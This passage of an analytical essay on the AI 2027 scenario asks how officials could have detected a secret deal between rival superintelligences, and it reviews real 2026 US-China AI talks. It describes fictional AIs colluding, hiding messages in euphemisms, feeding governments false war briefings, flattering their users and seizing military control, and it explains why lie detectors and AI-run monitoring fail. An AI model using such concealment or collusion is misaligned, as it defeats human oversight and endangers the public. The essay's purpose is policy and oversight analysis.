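But the agents came from one developer and were taking part in the same evaluation, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Unlike the AIs in AI 2027, they didn't have to bargain with a rival that had different goals, or get messages past the security services of two hostile countries. People also found out within days, partly because Hugging Face noticed it had been attacked. The private agreement in AI 2027 does no visible harm in 2028, so no victim comes forward.

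The agents also left messages that investigators could count. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 may contact Safer-4 less obviously, by putting euphemisms and hints into public writing that Safer-4 understands and humans don't. China could deny that these meant anything, and even the White House has to trust Safer-4's interpretation of them. If the AIs in the race ending communicate this way, an intelligence agency could read every message between them and still not realise they had made a deal.

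### Lie detectors

AI companies in the story have lie detectors for their models well before the vote on Agent-4, but understandably ignore them because of the false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 statements is a serious lie, and a detector flags 95% of lies and 5% of honest statements. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would then point to a real lie.

In the slowdown ending, the odds of detecting deception are better because researchers train a new detector on real lies, which weaker models find in the English messages between Agent-4's copies.

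Negotiators could have asked an AI whether it had ever exchanged messages with the other side's AI. That question has a definite answer, so a lie detector might handle it better than a question about the AI's ultimate goals. But to train the detector, someone would first have had to collect proven lies from a similar AI. A detector trained on Agent-4 might not work on Agent-5, which has a different design. OpenBrain relies instead on a tool that Agent-5 made.

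### Advice from older models

Agent-3 found the original evidence against Agent-4, and in the race ending the older, weaker AIs still flag some of Agent-4's lies after the vote. The safety team writes more urgent memos, but management ignores them, and nobody with authority acts on what the AIs find.

A government could have kept an older model on its own chips, disconnected from everything else, and used it to read the negotiating papers. The model couldn't have understood Consensus-1's design, but it might have noticed a missing option or a contradiction between two briefings, or asked why both superintelligences wanted the same thing.

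Agent-3 would have been a poor choice for a second opinion on Agent-5. It is reliable on technical questions that researchers can check, but on other subjects it tends to tell people what they want to hear. When OpenBrain's staff ask about the AI race, it mentions some serious theoretical concerns and adds that current methods seem to be working. It would probably have told officials who already trusted Agent-5 that they were right to do so.

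Agent-2 looks more useful, partly because neither superintelligence helped make it. *AI 2027* rates it as mostly aligned, though it flatters people and follows OpenBrain's party line. Both countries had it, since China stole its weights in February 2027. If each side had kept an unmodified copy, a joint team could have checked that the files matched and then given both copies the same documents. Nobody in the story tries this, and by 2029 Agent-2 would be badly outclassed.

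An independent adviser matters most when the evidence is about the main adviser or its allies. In the AI Futures Project's early-2026 scenario, the American government publishes a redacted version of its test results on Agent-4. Chinese researchers use Deep-1 to help interpret them, not knowing that it is working with Agent-4. Deep-1 encourages the researchers to doubt the results, and most of them remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is better aligned than the American model that helped expose it.

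### Comparing the two war scares

If the two governments had compared their AIs' 2028 warnings about the other side's weapons early enough, they might have found that both AIs described weapons that didn't exist yet.

Discovering the private agreement would have required each side to show an enemy some of its most secret intelligence and let the other side inspect a few of the supposed weapons sites. It would also have required analysts and satellite pictures that the AIs hadn't filtered. The best time to check was before the factories started production. Once both countries responded to the warnings by building weapons, the warnings became true, and by 2029 an inspector would have found plenty of weapons.

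False briefings would have been good evidence that the AIs were misaligned, but only weak evidence of an agreement. Two AIs that each wanted more factories and military access could separately decide to frighten their own governments. Even honest advisers in an arms race might overestimate the enemy. Evidence of coordination would have had to be more specific, such as both AIs inventing the same detail or changing their stories at the same time for no public reason.

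### Rewarding one AI for exposing the other

If DeepCent-2 had revealed the agreement, people could have learned everything at once. But it had little to gain from telling them, since they would probably have shut it down as well, and Washington would have needed a way to confirm the accusation.

There is also little to offer a single copy of Agent-4 that would turn it against the collective, because individual copies don't care about being shut down. The same may well be true of Agent-5, which works as a near-perfect hive mind. Human conspiracies are easier to break up because their members have interests outside the conspiracy.

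The early-2026 scenario comes close to this when Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other. The results are ambiguous, but the government still concludes in its report that a misaligned AI could probably protect its goals from further training, so developers would have to start again with a new model. The President shuts down Agent-4 because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". The race ending's committee had similarly uncertain evidence but put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to stop.

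The negotiators could have relied on Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 to examine each other only while the two AIs were rivals. By 2029, each would have vouched for the other, or staged a harmless disagreement to look independent. The negotiators needed to run these examinations in late 2027, before the AIs had anything to hide together.

### Talking without the AIs

A channel between the governments that no AI could read or advise on might have made several of the other methods possible. Officials could have compared the two misalignment cases in November 2027 and the two war scares in 2028. In 2029 they could have asked each other whose idea Consensus-1 was.

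The people using it would have needed enough technical knowledge to manage without AI advice, and governments would have had to train them before everyone came to depend on that advice. In the race ending, almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours a day by the end of 2027. Within a few months, losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend. A private room would also be little help if delegates brought their AIs with them, as they do at the 2028 summit in the slowdown ending, where some American delegates wear earpieces that give them Safer-4's advice and the Chinese delegates use laptops connected to DeepCent-2.

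Real governments have begun to set up a channel, though not one that excludes AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation treated it as an academic question and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser at the time, thinks Beijing naturally suspects a trap when Washington proposes to limit a technology. In November 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks about an emergency channel resumed in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

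In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both but called the technology AI rather than super intelligence, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

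The channel still lacks public operating rules. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that official statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

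Experts interviewed by VOA disagree somewhat about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests an alert when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computer systems. He points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

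The private agreement itself wouldn't meet Chan's standard, because it causes no obvious harm until it is too late. It would meet Triolo's only if the AIs hacked something to communicate and a human noticed. Sisson's category covers the warning signs in Agent-4, so a channel that used it could have carried the safety team's evidence to Beijing in September 2027. But Washington would still have had to tell its main rival that America's best AI might be untrustworthy.

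Bessent also said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in AI's military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the race ending, commanders give up that principle in 2028. Keeping it would have slowed Agent-5's takeover of the military, but it wouldn't have exposed the private agreement, because officers who approved every order could still have depended on Agent-5 for everything they knew about the enemy.

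### Hopeless by 2029, or badly handled?

On one reading of the story, detection was impossible by the time of the treaty. Agent-5 advised the officials, and the AIs ran the monitoring and security that could have exposed them. Every method above needed something that people had to set up earlier, such as frozen copies or an offline adviser. Even a suspicious negotiator who asked good questions in 2029 would have had no independent way to check the answers.

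In its early-2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project gives three reasons why many world leaders accept Consensus-1: they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, the AIs can easily trick them, and they have few alternatives besides war. These reasons only partly apply to the race ending. The leaders there know that Consensus-1 will replace both countries' AIs, so they understand the size of the change but are wrong about whom it serves. They are at least as easy to trick. The AIs partly caused the lack of alternatives, because the war scares produced the arms race that the treaty ends. The two governments could also have agreed to stop building weapons without accepting a new AI, but nobody in the story seems to propose this.

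The other reading is that the plot needs unusually passive officials, which is a fair criticism of some parts. The General Secretary is frightened of misalignment in November 2027, yet within months his government is following the Chinese AIs' advice to build up its military. The slowdown ending offers an explanation, that China can't slow down alone and convinces itself a quick fix will work, but the race ending offers none. Oddly, no government seems to keep a small team that works without AI, even though intelligence agencies have specifically worried about a rogue AI allying itself with an adversary.

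In *AI 2027*'s defence, Agent-5 influences important people by giving them excellent advice, trading favours and supplying evidence for what they already believe. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible when the target is an American government that is winning the race, but less plausible when it is a Chinese leader who has just tried to stop it.

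Some critics think the AI Futures Project expects too much of officials. One reader of the early-2026 scenario said it gives the public and the US government credit for "too much competency". He predicts that evidence of Agent-4's misalignment would make headlines for a day before people went back to arguing about something else. He cites a survey in which only 28% of respondents knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, while 45% thought it looked up answers in a database. But public ignorance is weak evidence about what security officials would do, and alarm over Mythos did push a fairly uninterested American administration into talks with China.

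In the early-2026 scenario, officials are somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo finds its rapid crisis and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Even this more competent government learns of the secret deal from Elara-3 rather than through interrogation or surveillance. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, just as Safer-4 does in the slowdown ending.

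The view that officials had no hope of discovering the private agreement therefore seems right about 2029, but the view that blames their passivity is more convincing for late 2027. Their decisive failure was keeping Agent-4 in use, which left them without an honest AI when the bargaining began.

### Whether Plan A answers the failure

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, would delay superintelligence until 2040. If the delay held, people would negotiate the main agreement before any superintelligence could advise both sides or make its own private deal.

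This is a good answer to the timing problem. The methods above are much more promising against AIs that humans can still partly understand, and governments would have years to practise them. Foreign inspectors might also notice problems that a government had missed or preferred to ignore in its own companies.

A delay wouldn't by itself show whether an AI is honest. If governments relied on their most capable models to oversee the AI companies, they could slowly recreate the situation of 2029, with AIs checking AIs and people approving the results. Plan A would need inspectors who stay independent of the systems they inspect, and a rule for what happens if nobody can tell whether a model is safe when the delay ends.

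It would also need leaders to accept limits while they think they are ahead, which the President in the race ending refused to do. At the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.
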